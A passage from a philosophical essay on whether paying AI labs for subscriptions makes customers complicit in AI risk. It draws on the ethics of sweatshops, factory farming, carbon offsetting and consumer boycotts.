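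She thinks only some shoppers condone or connive, because many have other reasons for what they buy. They may be too poor to buy anything else, or may already put all their effort into fighting climate change. The producer can't see these reasons, so it can't tell a shopper who condones its practices from one who doesn't. A lab likewise can't tell whether a subscriber approves of its strategy or has never thought about it.

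The third way is by contributing, and Lawford-Smith thinks it applies to shoppers without that qualification. Her argument depends on the chance that a purchase triggers a new order. If the chance is 1 in 100, she says, a shopper can expect to have been complicit after 100 purchases. (The average number of triggered orders would be one, but the chance of having triggered at least one is only about 63%.) This is the argument from thresholds again, so Budolfson's objections apply. Lawford-Smith's conclusion that shoppers are complicit therefore depends partly on what their purchases change.

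The third way is also harder to apply to AI. Lawford-Smith divides labour injustice into small wrongs, such as a minute of one worker's day at a sewing machine, and argues that a shopper has a realistic chance of causing one of them. She accepts that a shopper has almost no chance of affecting global labour injustice as a whole. The risk of an AI catastrophe does not obviously divide into small wrongs with separate victims, so a subscriber may likewise have almost no chance of affecting it.

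Brock judges shoppers more severely, because she thinks they can also be complicit by associating with a wrongdoer in a way that signals approval, for instance through brand loyalty. Lawford-Smith rejects this for most shoppers, who never meet anyone from the company. Brock's view fits some business customers better, since a company that lets a lab use its name in an advertisement lends the lab its reputation as well as paying it.

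In *Against Vibes Part 2*, the computer scientist Bowman argues that endorsing AI companies matters more than paying them. Bowman says the companies are funded by investment and debt, so a subscription does not support their power and even a worldwide boycott would leave it intact. Bowman thinks people support that power when they use the products uncritically or repeat the companies' claims. Bowman still regards largely refusing to pay as an important line to draw, and has spent only $10 on the technology, for experiments. The claim about money is doubtful for a lab with $16.3 billion of revenue, but the point about endorsement doesn't depend on it.

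### Driver and Martin on factory farming

Julia Driver defends a broader idea of taking part. Lamey (2017), in *Review of The Moral Complexities of Eating Meat*, considers her chapter the best of the book's replies to the inefficacy objection. Driver imagines several people pushing a corpse into a river to hide it. One is so weak that her pushing adds nothing. Driver argues that the weak person is still accountable, because people judge what the group did and judge her as part of it.

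The example is convincing, but the people at the river have a plan and the weak one has joined it. Shoppers have no such plan with the farmer or with each other. Driver's second argument doesn't need a shared plan. Even if a single purchase has no effect, a policy of buying meat surely does, which is a reason to follow a better policy. This would appeal to rule-consequentialists, who judge an act by whether it follows rules that have good results when people generally adopt them. For someone who cares only about their own effects, the argument is stronger for chicken than for AI. Norcross's typical American would eat 1,250 chickens in 50 years, while ten years of a $20-a-month subscription comes to $2,400, which is still very little to a large lab.

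In *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming*, Martin (2014) tries to explain how shoppers can take part in a wrong without a plan. She begins with Elizabeth Harman's idea that a person can be a "joint cause" of something without making a difference to it. If six people carry a coffin that four could manage, each of the six is a joint cause of its moving. Harman thinks helping to cause a wrong in this way can matter morally.

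Martin agrees but thinks complicity requires more than being a joint cause. A vegetarian who splits a restaurant bill with friends who eat meat is a joint cause of factory farming, because some of the money pays for the meat. So is someone who orders the vegetarian dish at a restaurant that also serves factory-farmed meat, and such dishes often carry a higher mark-up. Martin doesn't think either person is complicit.

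The person who buys a factory-farmed chicken is different, in her view, because they join a group of consumers whose economic function is to signal demand for a type of product. Here the product is meat at the low prices that crowded farms make possible. Companies need to predict demand, and they do so from what buyers do as a group. Buying one chicken may not change the signal, but the buyer still fills a role that the producer relies on.

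Buyers join the group only if they also have the relevant knowledge or are to blame for lacking it. Martin considers adding further requirements, such as a commitment to endorsing how the farms operate, but leaves the question open. She adapted the idea from Saba Bazargan's work on soldiers, and admits that an army is much more clearly organised around a set of aims than a market is.

A commenter challenged Martin with the example of a diner who orders the vegetarian dish so that the restaurant can expand and sell more meat. That diner seems complicit, which suggests that the intention matters and the group does not. Martin agreed that acting with this goal is worse, perhaps because it shows a more vicious character, but she was not convinced that the goal determines whether someone is complicit.

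Her account fits AI customers better than Kutz's does, since labs, like farms, have to plan for demand. It also suggests a difference between the two customers: a flat subscription shows only that someone wants the chatbot, while the usage of a company that pays by use shows the lab which model it wants and how much of it. A company that always moves to the most powerful model available belongs to the group that signals demand for more powerful models, but it is much less clear that a company that stays with an older, cheaper model does. A subscriber who would be happy with today's chatbot forever may be signalling demand for something they don't want, because the lab sees only the renewal.

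### Duties that come from benefiting

People who took no part in a wrong may still owe something because they gained from it. Butt defends this "beneficiary pays" principle in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* and applies it even to people who benefited from injustice involuntarily.

Goodin and Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, imagine someone who discovers at 50 that their father bribed an official to get them into Harvard. The next candidate on the waiting list missed out and had a fairly unhappy life, in and out of prison. The graduate can't give back an education, but Goodin and Barry think they should give up its monetary value to them. If the evidence of bribery is inconclusive, they can give up part of that value, so they would owe $30,000 if there were a 30% chance that a $100,000 benefit came from a bribe. They would still have to give up the money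 if a fire had destroyed the waiting list and nobody could identify the victim.

Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, think that benefiting from a wrong is not enough by itself to create a special duty to its victims. If a thief gives Susan a stolen car, she must return it, even if she knew nothing of the theft, because keeping it would prolong the harm to its owner. But if Bill and Susan meet in a café where Bill has gone to escape a terrorist bomb, and they later make a fortune together, Barry and Wiens think they owe the bomb's victims nothing special. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) likewise argues that a strong duty to give up a benefit requires more than having received it.

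If the subscriber pays $20 a month and saves $100 worth of time, they gain $80. Under Goodin and Barry's method, a subscriber who sees a 30% chance that this gain is wrongful would give up 30% of it, or $24 a month. It is hard to say who should receive the money, because everyone on Earth bears the risk, including the subscriber.

On Barry and Wiens's account, the subscriber looks more like Bill in the café than Susan with the car, because the time the subscriber saves did not belong to anyone else. But they also recognise a duty when someone benefits from a practice that violates other people's claims, as when men win promotions at a law firm that holds women back. If everyone has a claim not to face a serious risk without consent, AI customers might have a duty of this kind.

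Customers also differ from the Harvard graduate in seeking out the benefit and paying for it. Avia Pasternak, whom Lawford-Smith cites, argues that people who knowingly seek a benefit from injustice may owe the victims more than they gained. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, suggests that the duty may vary with intent, so someone who opposes the injustice they benefit from could owe less. These duties concern what people owe once they have benefited, so they do not show that paying for AI is wrong, and they would fall on free users as well.

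### Whether complicity spreads too far

If a payment can make someone complicit without making a difference, it is hard to say where complicity stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who eats a salad at a steakhouse and tips a waiter who will spend the money on meat. Few people would think the tip is wrong. Defenders of the view can reply that tipping is not a way of taking part in meat production, but they then have to explain what counts as taking part. The encyclopedia also gives the example of Darryl, who never buys wrongfully produced meat but may be complicit too, because he does nothing to stop others from producing it.

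Requiring a causal link doesn't rule out enough cases, since the tip helps to pay for the meat. Martin's consumer groups do better, because a tip signals demand for good service. Lepora and Goodin can accept that nearly everyone is complicit in something and say that most people are complicit only slightly. Prindle Institute (2022) adds the condition that people must have reasonable alternatives, so someone who would otherwise be homeless may do business with a racist estate agent. Others accept that complicity is everywhere and treat avoiding it as an ideal to work towards. Iris Marion Young thought that blame was the wrong way to think about such widely shared injustice.

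Some of the people who might be complicit in AI risk are easier to excuse than others:

- **Taxpayers** help to pay when a government buys AI services, but the law compels them to pay, so they fail Lepora and Goodin's test of voluntariness. The officials who choose the supplier do not have this excuse.
- **Free users** give a lab no money, though they may add to the user numbers that it shows to investors. Driver argues that it would be wrong even for a vegan to eat meat that someone else had thrown away, because the vegan would be benefiting from other people's misdeeds while keeping clean hands. If she is right, free users can't claim to be innocent just because they don't pay.
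- **Cloud customers** vary. A firm that only rents storage from Amazon is like the diner who orders the vegetarian dish. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon is asking for a frontier model, and using an intermediary makes little difference if it knows that.
- **Employees** who use a company's account may have had no say in the purchase.

These results weaken the idea that paying is special, though they are not absurd. A free user who recommends a chatbot to a million followers may do more for the lab than a subscriber who tells nobody.

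Customers can also object that they want the product and not the risk. This is a good reply to Kutz, whose principle requires an intention to take part, but a poor one to Lepora and Goodin, for whom the person who sells the drill can be complicit even while wanting only the money and regretting the robbery.

A better version of the objection is that the risk is not essential to the product. Budolfson rejects the argument from expected effects but still thinks people should avoid meat. His reason, according to Lamey, is that harm is highly essential to producing it. A chatbot is different because a lab could keep selling today's model without ever training a more dangerous one.

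Suppose someone hires a plumber, knowing that he spends part of his earnings on burglary tools. The customer wants a working tap, and the plumbing harms nobody. They seem less complicit than someone who buys a stolen painting, which they could not have had without the theft. Paying for a chatbot resembles both cases. The chatbot exists because the lab built a frontier model, and the lab sells it partly to pay for the next one. But if METR's reviewers are right, most of the danger lies in models that do not exist yet, and the subscriber may never have wanted those models, unlike a company that is already planning its products around them.

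## The view that paying is permissible or does good

Defenders of paying for AI use several arguments, some of which conflict. For example, a subscriber who says that $20 is too little to matter can't consistently take credit for the good it does at a careful lab.

### Trade that benefits both sides

In the best-known philosophical defence of the sweatshop trade, *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2007) points out that most sweatshop workers choose their jobs. Their other options may be terrible, but taking the job is strong evidence that they prefer it. A boycott that closes the factory therefore probably harms them. It also overrides a decision that matters a great deal to them, since many work to feed a family or keep a child in school. Zwolinski concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to take away the option of sweatshop work.

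He doesn't think poverty undermines the argument. A mugging victim who hands over his wallet has chosen under threat, but a passer-by who stopped him from handing it over, in the belief that death is better than dishonour, would still be acting wrongly.

The economist Benjamin Powell's *In Defense of "Sweatshops"* (2008) describes a study of 43 press accusations against factories in 11 countries. In nine of the countries, average reported pay for a 70-hour week matched or exceeded the average income. One Honduran factory paid $3.10 for a ten-hour day when nearly half of Hondurans earned less than $2. These comparisons don't show what the same workers would have earned elsewhere. Online commenters on the essay cited a randomised trial in Ethiopia that examined this. Most people who got factory jobs left within months, those who stayed had more serious health problems, and incomes after a year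 were not clearly higher.

*Is It Ethical to Buy Sweatshop Products?* (Powell, 2025) concludes that it is. In *Sweatshop Boycotts*, Peng and Powell (2024) cite an estimate that the reaction to the Rana Plaza collapse, including boycotts, had reduced garment employment in Bangladesh by 28.3%, or roughly 1.13 million jobs, by 2017. They say a reasonable person could judge that the boycotts did more harm than good, even if the safety improvements prevented a second disaster on the same scale.

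Critics reply that a trade can benefit both sides and still be wrong. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that exploiting people can be worse than having nothing to do with them, even if the deal benefits both sides, both agree to it and nobody else suffers. If A bakes a cake alone and offers B a slice, B can't complain that the slice is small. But if A supplies the oven and ingredients and B does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them. A could have chosen a different baker, but once B has baked the cake, A can't decide alone how much B gets. Kates thinks a factory's earnings belong to its owner and workers in the same way.

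His objection is about unfair shares, and AI customers have little reason to complain about theirs. The condition that nobody else suffers is harder for them to meet. A subscription may benefit both the subscriber and the lab, but other people also bear the risk. Zwolinski accepts a limit of this kind. The choices he wants others to respect are "largely self-regarding", and a believer whose religion tells him to murder unbelievers has no claim to be left alone. So if frontier development seriously endangers people who never agreed to it, mutual benefit alone cannot justify the trade.

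Peng and Powell's view of forced labour supports the same conclusion. They find it much easier to justify boycotting goods made by Uyghur forced labourers in China, because people who have to be threatened into a job are probably better off without it. Nobody has threatened the neighbours into accepting AI risk, but they haven't chosen it either, so their exposure isn't evidence that they prefer it. A defender of the trade would have to show in some other way that the neighbours stand to gain more than they risk.

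Zwolinski also concedes in *Answering the Left-Libertarian Critique of Sweatshops* that selling a rope for $50 to someone sinking in quicksand may be an ordinary, if distasteful, exchange, but certainly isn't if the seller pushed them in. A company that buys a model to defend itself against hackers using similar models is something like the person who was pushed. That counts against the labs and gives this customer a better excuse than most.

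### What the tools are worth to their users

The benefit to customers should be weighed, even if it doesn't settle the question. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates this benefit for American adults, using surveys of 1,491 users of AI tools in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw a random sum between $1 and $500 and said whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for it. The paper uses the answers to estimate what share of users would keep their access at each price, and from that the average value of a month's access.

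| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The total for 2026 is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The mean is far above the median because some people value the tools very highly. About 12% turned down even $500, and the calculation caps the value of each person's access at that amount, so the true mean could be higher. It could also be lower, because the offers were hypothetical and people may say they would refuse money they would actually take.

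The study leaves out effects on people who are not party to the trade. To see how much that could matter, suppose that the AI industry creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year, or 8 million expected deaths. The $172.3 billion benefit to American consumers would then be about $21,500 per expected death, while American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million. If the risk were one in a million, the benefit would be about $21.5 million per expected death and might outweigh the harm. These calculations exclude benefits to businesses and to the rest of the world. They also compare the value of today's tools with a danger that comes mostly from future ones, and users could keep much of that value if development stopped tomorrow.

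The survey asked about giving up every AI tool at once. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, so most people who boycotted one lab would lose much less than the figures suggest.

### If this customer stops, another may take its place

People at every level of the industry can say that someone else would take their place if they stopped. Subscribers can say it about other subscribers, labs about their rivals, and governments about other countries.

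Philosophers have worked this argument out most fully for careers. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. By the same reasoning, if Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she makes the climate worse only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would have with the next applicant. MacAskill thinks she might leave the company's victims better off if she gives away much of her salary and the next applicant would have kept it. He doesn't extend this to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man.

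The careers charity he helped to found, 80,000 Hours, later warned that people were misusing the argument. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) points out that replacement is usually partial. If an employer can't find anyone else as good, or anyone at all at that salary, turning the job down makes a difference, and half of a large harm is still large. Most moral theories other than consequentialism also hold that some acts are wrong even when replacement is complete. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway.

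Customers are harder to replace than employees. A company with one vacancy hires one person, so an applicant who withdraws makes room for another. A lab with computing capacity to spare can sell to everyone who asks. If one subscriber leaves, the next would have signed up anyway, and nobody takes the empty place. Replacement becomes more likely when capacity is scarce and the lab is turning business away. (Whether the lab needs the money at all is a separate question.)

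A leading lab that stopped would lose many of its staff and customers to rivals, but the rivals might still take longer to reach the same point, and a delay could be valuable. The same is true of a country that held its labs back. The excuse that stopping alone would achieve little is also somewhat circular when competitors use it about each other. Suppose three labs would each stop if the other two did. The excuse would be true for each of them, but it would not give any of them a reason to refuse an agreement under which all three would stop.

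The replacement argument excuses a customer when replacement is nearly complete, the replacement would behave at least as badly, and paying would be wrong only because of its effect on the outcome. It does not count against Kutz's and Martin's view that a person can take part in a wrong that would have happened anyway.

### Paying the more careful lab

Amodei's "race to the top" argument is a defence of a lab, but customers can use a version of it. Their money helps a careful lab hire good researchers, and may give it more say when governments write rules. It also shows other labs that customers will pay for caution. Deliberately buying from a company to reward its conduct is sometimes called a buycott.

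An obvious objection is that the money also funds a competitor in the same race. How serious this is depends on where the customer's money was going before. Suppose, in invented units, that $240 paid to a careless lab adds three units of risk and $240 paid to a careful lab adds one. Switching a subscription from the careless lab to the careful one, as someone who left ChatGPT for Claude in 2026 may have hoped to do, reduces risk by two units. Someone who had never paid for AI and subscribes to the careful lab adds one unit.

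That new subscription would do good only if the careful lab made its rivals safer by more than it added to the danger itself, perhaps by developing precautions that they copy. But a careful lab that grows quickly may also frighten its rivals into moving faster, which would add to the danger. If counting this effect raised the careful lab's figure from one to four, even switching would make things worse.

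Customers also have to work out which lab is careful. METR's reviewers, who read an internal report that customers never see, still could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models. Most customers can rely only on published policies and news stories, and Calvin complained that Anthropic had retreated from one of its published commitments. The lab can't tell from a payment whether a customer admires its caution or likes how its chatbot writes, so a customer who wants to reward caution should at least tell the lab.

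This is still the best argument for someone who was going to pay for AI anyway. It gives them a reason to compare labs, but it doesn't show that someone who has never paid should start.

### What it costs to abstain

If only people who worry about AI stop using it, they may lose influence to people who don't worry. Suppose two policy researchers, one worried and one not, each write ten reports a year for officials, and a chatbot would let each of them write 20. If both use it, each writes half of the reports officials read, but if the worried one abstains, the other writes two thirds. The same could happen in newspapers, universities and companies, wherever AI helps people get more done.

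Safety researchers have a more direct reason to pay. To find out whether a model deceives its users, they have to run it, often thousands of times, and a lab may charge them for every token. They can do some of this work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, but the results may not hold for the newest commercial models.

A vegetarian faces no comparable cost, because giving up meat doesn't make anyone worse at arguing against factory farms.

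However, this argument can justify only some uses of AI, such as a researcher's experiments and perhaps a journalist's subscription. It doesn't justify using a chatbot to plan meals. Most users would lose little influence by stopping. Half of the respondents to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2026 survey would give up AI for a month for about $11, and those who valued it most used it often or at work.

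A worried researcher could also choose something between paying for everything and using nothing, such as paying to use AI in experiments but writing letters without it, or waiting to subscribe until the work requires it. And people who come to depend on a tool for their living may find it harder to believe that the tool is dangerous, so continuing to use it could make worried customers less concerned about the risks.

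### Paying and offsetting

A customer could also keep paying and try to cancel out the risk with a donation. The closest model is carbon offsetting, where people pay for measures that remove or prevent as much carbon dioxide as they emit. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects the view that offsetting is morally the same as never having emitted. If it were, the paper notes, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt for $210. A subscriber who pays $240 a year for a chatbot may be tempted to offset the risk in a similar way.

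Barry and Cullity (2022) argue in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* that some offsets work and others don't. In their main example, motor boats on a river release a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg goes boating and runs a machine that extracts as much toxin as her boat adds. Together, her boating and extracting put nobody downstream in more danger than if she had stayed at home.

Another boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip and then goes out himself. The river again ends up no dirtier than if he had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity think he acts wrongly. They compare the result with what would happen if neither man went boating. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, suggests a reason for this verdict: the boater would be using Ned's wrongful plan to give himself permission for something that nobody may do. Carbon offsets also come in the two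 kinds, since planting trees removes carbon dioxide from the air, while giving people cleaner stoves prevents emissions.

A donation towards defences against engineered viruses is a little like Meg's machine, because it makes everyone safer no matter whose model helped to design the virus. A donation to a campaign that persuades a rival lab to slow down is more like paying Ned. Safety research that rival labs use to make their models less dangerous is like the cleaner stoves. So on Barry and Cullity's view, much of what a donor to AI safety can fund is the wrong kind of offset.

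Berkey is more lenient. If running the machine and paying Ned both cost $100, he thinks the downstreamers have much less reason to object when the boater pays Ned, because the boater had an acceptable way to go boating and didn't need Ned's bad intentions to justify the trip. This argument helps an AI subscriber only if the risk can be removed directly at a similar price.

The donation must also go beyond what the customer already owes. In another of Barry and Cullity's cases, the people downstream have hired a boater to extract 100 units of toxin, so he can't count that work as an offset for his own trip. Likewise, someone who has already promised $240 a year to a safety charity can't count that gift as an offset for a subscription.

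The size of the donation depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose again that the lab creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and that the subscriber's share, in proportion to revenue, is about a tenth of an expected death (0.096). Suppose also that $1 billion of donations would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which prevents 800,000 expected deaths, or 0.0008 for each dollar. The subscriber then needs to give:

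0.096 ÷ 0.0008 = $120

The chatbot and the offset together would cost $360 a year. If donations were only a tenth as effective, the offset would cost $1,200. If the subscription added only a hundredth of its proportionate share of the risk, the offset would cost $1.20. The subscriber who gains $80 a month ($960 a year) from the chatbot could pay the $360 or the $1.20 out of that gain, but not the $1,200.

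A further objection is that the people the donation protects may not be the people the payment endangers. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson raised this about carbon. Berkey's *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* describes it as Stefánsson's main reason for preferring donations to highly effective charities over offsets. In their reply, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity agree that the objection works against someone who pollutes one river and cleans another. But they think emitting carbon and removing it can be more like shaking a bag of numbered balls, one for each person, from which someone is about to draw a victim. Shaking the bag will probably change who is harmed, but it makes nobody more likely to be harmed.

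Stefánsson's objection is weaker for human extinction than for carbon, because extinction would kill everyone alive, so the donation protects the same people the payment endangers. The objection is stronger for lesser harms. If a lab's model helps criminals shut down hospitals in one country and the donation protects patients in another, the donor is like Greg.

Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets lag a year behind emissions that stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, the expected harm from a lifetime's emissions falls from about six months of lost life to four hours. The harm from AI may come much sooner. If the risk from a subscription is spread evenly over the next ten years, and the safety research funded by a donation starts to help only after two, the donation does not reduce the first fifth of the risk.

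Even if the subscriber offsets the expected harm completely, one can still ask why they don't cancel and give the whole $360 away. On the first set of figures, that would prevent 0.288 expected deaths, while paying and offsetting prevents none on balance. Barry and Cullity admit that they can't answer this question by appealing to offsetting. But the same question applies to anything people buy for themselves, including cinema tickets, so it is not a special objection to paying for AI.

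## The view that customers should act together

Customers can cancel or offset a subscription on their own. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought that private choices like these could never be enough when millions of people together sustain an injustice. She developed this view mainly by thinking about sweatshops.

### Young's social connection model

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes made in the Philippines. It ordered from an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among many small factories, which sent some of it to people sewing at home. Workers' wages in such chains are often less than 6% of the retail price.

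Everyone in a sweatshop's supply chain has an excuse. The factory owner is close to bankruptcy, and a competitor would undercut any owner who paid more. The exporter is under pressure from the brands. Governments of poor countries say they need the investment. Young blames some of these people anyway, including managers who break labour laws and the thugs they hire to beat workers. But punishing them doesn't remove the pressures that produced the sweatshop, and she expects two more factories to open elsewhere for each one that shuts.

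She calls this a structural injustice. Many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules, and together they expose large groups to domination or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while others gain.

People usually assign responsibility by looking for someone to blame who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly. Young calls this the liability model and applies it to the managers and the thugs. For everyone else whose actions contribute to the harm, including shoppers, she adds a "social connection model". On this model, the guilt of some people doesn't excuse the rest. People also have to question conditions they normally take for granted, such as brands putting more money and attention into advertising than into paying workers. The aim is to change what happens next rather than to assign blame for the past. Everyone who takes part shares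 the responsibility, because nobody can identify their own portion of the harm. They can fulfil that responsibility only by acting with others.

So a shopper who never buys another sweatshop shirt has not yet done what Young asks. She might do more by persuading her city council to change what it buys. In 2003 Milwaukee's council voted unanimously to require that clothing for city staff come from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

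A *New York Times* advice columnist, quoted by the website Big Medium, gave similar advice to a reader who found AI immoral. The columnist thought refusing to use AI would make little difference to the technology companies, and recommended using it in limited ways while joining a group that works on the problem.

Frontier labs make much the same excuse as Young's factory owners when they say that a rival would overtake them if they slowed down. But responsibility is spread among fewer people in AI than in clothing. A few companies decide which models to build, and they know about the danger, so the liability model may be enough for judging the labs. Young's model is more useful when applied to their customers. Its emphasis on the future also suits a catastrophe that people can still prevent.

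### Four measures applied to two customers

Young published a longer version of the essay in 2006, the year she died, and her unfinished book on the subject, *Responsibility for Justice*, appeared in 2011. According to a review of the book, she lets people decide, to some extent, how much to do, but gives four measures of what others can ask of them: their power over the problem, their privilege, their interest in solving it, and their collective ability (their capacity to organise with others).

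A company that spends $1 million a year with a lab has more power over it than a subscriber who pays $20 a month. The lab probably has a salesperson whose job is to keep the company happy, but nobody there will notice one subscriber's complaint.

**Privilege** is harder to compare. Young expects more of people who gain from an injustice, partly because they can change their habits with less hardship. The company gains more money from AI than the subscriber does, but stopping would also be harder for the company.

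Victims usually have the strongest interest in ending an injustice, and Young says they share responsibility for ending it. She notes that factory monitoring schemes are often ineffective when they leave out the workers. In the AI case, both customers are possible victims. The company's managers want to survive as much as the subscriber does, but their jobs also give them an interest in more capable models at lower prices.

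Subscribers have little ability to act together as subscribers, because they don't know one another and only the lab has the list of names. They may have more as members of existing groups. A teacher who pays for a chatbot at home might also sit on the committee that chooses her school's software, or belong to a union that could take up the issue. A company that uses the lab's models can work through a trade association, where it will meet other customers of the same lab.

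By these measures, the company generally has the larger share of the duty. But the teacher on the committee has a larger share than a subscriber with no such position, although both pay $20.

### Nussbaum's objection

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, thought this view let people off too easily. Suppose someone has a duty to do something about sweatshops this year and does nothing. By the end of the year they have failed in that duty, and it seems right to blame them. If blame is never appropriate, they can fail in the same duty year after year without ever being blamed.

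Barry and Ferracioli make the same point in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They ask how Young would judge the shoppers and executives who still haven't acted in twenty years' time, after millions more people have suffered. If she wouldn't hold their failure against them, people have little incentive to act now, but if she would, her view comes much closer to the liability model. Rastogi (2025) likewise argues that Young was wrong to separate political responsibility from moral responsibility. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* defends Young on the grounds that punishment leads people to look for a culprit, and a structural injustice doesn't have one.

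Young did allow people to criticise one another for doing too little. It is hard to see how criticising someone for failing in a duty differs from blaming them, so Nussbaum's objection seems right. But it changes Young's view less than it might appear to, because people would be blamed for doing nothing, not for having paid. A subscriber who campaigns for AI regulation would escape blame, while someone who has never bought or done anything in connection with AI might not. And since nobody can work on every injustice, someone who campaigns on housing instead could reasonably say that they had done their share.

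Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. She thought accused people become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. Barry and Ferracioli doubt this. The anti-sweatshop movement loudly blamed Nike, and they think this made it easier to mobilise ordinary shoppers.

They also deny that the liability model would excuse shoppers. If two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, the law holds both liable, though neither fire was necessary. Some lawyers use a test that covers smaller contributions, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result. Suppose a lab needs $10 million for a project and collects $12 million in $20 payments. Any 500,000 of those payments would be enough, and each payment in that set would be needed to reach $10 million, so every payment passes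 the test. The test would make customers causes of the project, but it would also make the vegetarian who splits a restaurant bill with meat-eaters a cause of the meat purchase, and Martin did not consider that vegetarian complicit.

Others doubt that taking part creates the responsibility. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* suggests that participants seem responsible because most of them also meet some other condition that matters, such as benefiting from the injustice or being able to correct it. If so, a legislator who has never paid for AI could have a greater duty to act than most subscribers.

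### Nefsky on helping without making a difference

The inefficacy objection applies to joint action too, since one more person joining a campaign will rarely decide whether it succeeds.

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises a reply she published the following year as *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*. She thinks people wrongly assume that an act can help bring about a result only if the result might depend on it. Many people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton thought their vote would help her win. Nefsky thinks they were right about helping, though she suspects that few of them imagined their vote would decide the election.

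Not every contribution helps, however. Nefsky argues that an act that could be part of the cause of a result helps only if, when the person acts, the result might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people do the same. Suppose a lab would agree to outside inspections if 100,000 subscribers threatened to leave, and 60,000 have signed up so far. The next person to sign will almost certainly not be the 100,000th, but signing still helps because the campaign could fail for lack of signatures. Another signature would not help if the lab had already agreed, or if it had so much investment that it would ignore any number of subscribers.

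In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo challenges this solution. A person who cares only about making a difference can accept that signing counts as helping and still ask why they should help when the outcome will be the same. Nefsky's account is more persuasive to people who already want to contribute but worry that doing so would be pointless.

Nefsky also argues that duties of this kind are imperfect, Kant's term for duties that leave people some choice about when to act on them. Someone who cares about the climate should avoid driving often enough over the years, but does no wrong by driving on one sunny Sunday. On this view, a worried customer could still pay for AI in some months. An imperfect duty is less suited to a boycott, because organisers need everyone to stop buying at the same time.

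### From the 2023 forum debate to Marcus's boycott

In 2023, soon after OpenAI began charging $20 a month for the better version of ChatGPT, effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) debated on their online forum whether to boycott it. The post that started the debate took no side. It suggested that people who joined a boycott would be more convincing when they warned others about AI because they had given something up, and noted that animal rights campaigners usually don't eat meat. But it also suggested that one subscription changed little or nothing and that talk of boycotts could distract from lobbying and safety research.

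One commenter thought the case would be stronger if an organised AI safety movement existed. Another doubted that a mass movement would help, since even policy experts didn't yet know what to demand. A third said that a boycott's power was mainly symbolic, so people would have to give up all chatbots, which would take them out of the public conversation. A fourth argued that OpenAI was taking safety more seriously than one would expect of a large company and deserved to be rewarded for it.

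The participants were mostly asking what they and their friends should do. Three years later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus addressed the whole public. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he accused the frontier labs of knowingly doing something irreversible and very dangerous without the public's consent.

Marcus's main evidence was what people at the labs had said that month. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had written that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with human values. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar admission a few days earlier. Marcus acknowledged that some of this might be marketing.

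Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely because humans live in too many places, are too varied and resilient, and would fight back. He sums this up as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". He worries about catastrophes such as engineered diseases, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on power grids and other vital systems.

This doesn't make Marcus's use of Hubinger's statement inconsistent. Someone who fires into a crowd with a gun they believe is loaded acts recklessly, even if a bystander knows that the gun is probably empty. The labs' beliefs can count against them in the same way. But those beliefs don't show how dangerous the labs' work is, so Marcus needs separate evidence for the disasters he does expect.

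He wants labs to pause building, "or at least deploying", AI that people cannot trust, and to stop giving it access to the internet. The boycott would end once the labs had fixed these problems. He thinks the trouble with current models is that they are unreliable, not that they are too clever. He contrasts them with older, deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and says that no route planner has ever hacked a website on its own.

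However, determinism is a poor test of trustworthiness. Engineers can largely remove the randomness from a language model by making it always choose the most likely next word, and it will then give the same wrong answer every time.

Marcus calls a boycott a last resort. He testified to the US Senate in 2023 and came away hopeful, but he says that senators have since put nothing substantial to a vote and that the White House is too close to OpenAI. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China.

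### Pressure, condemnation and vigilantism

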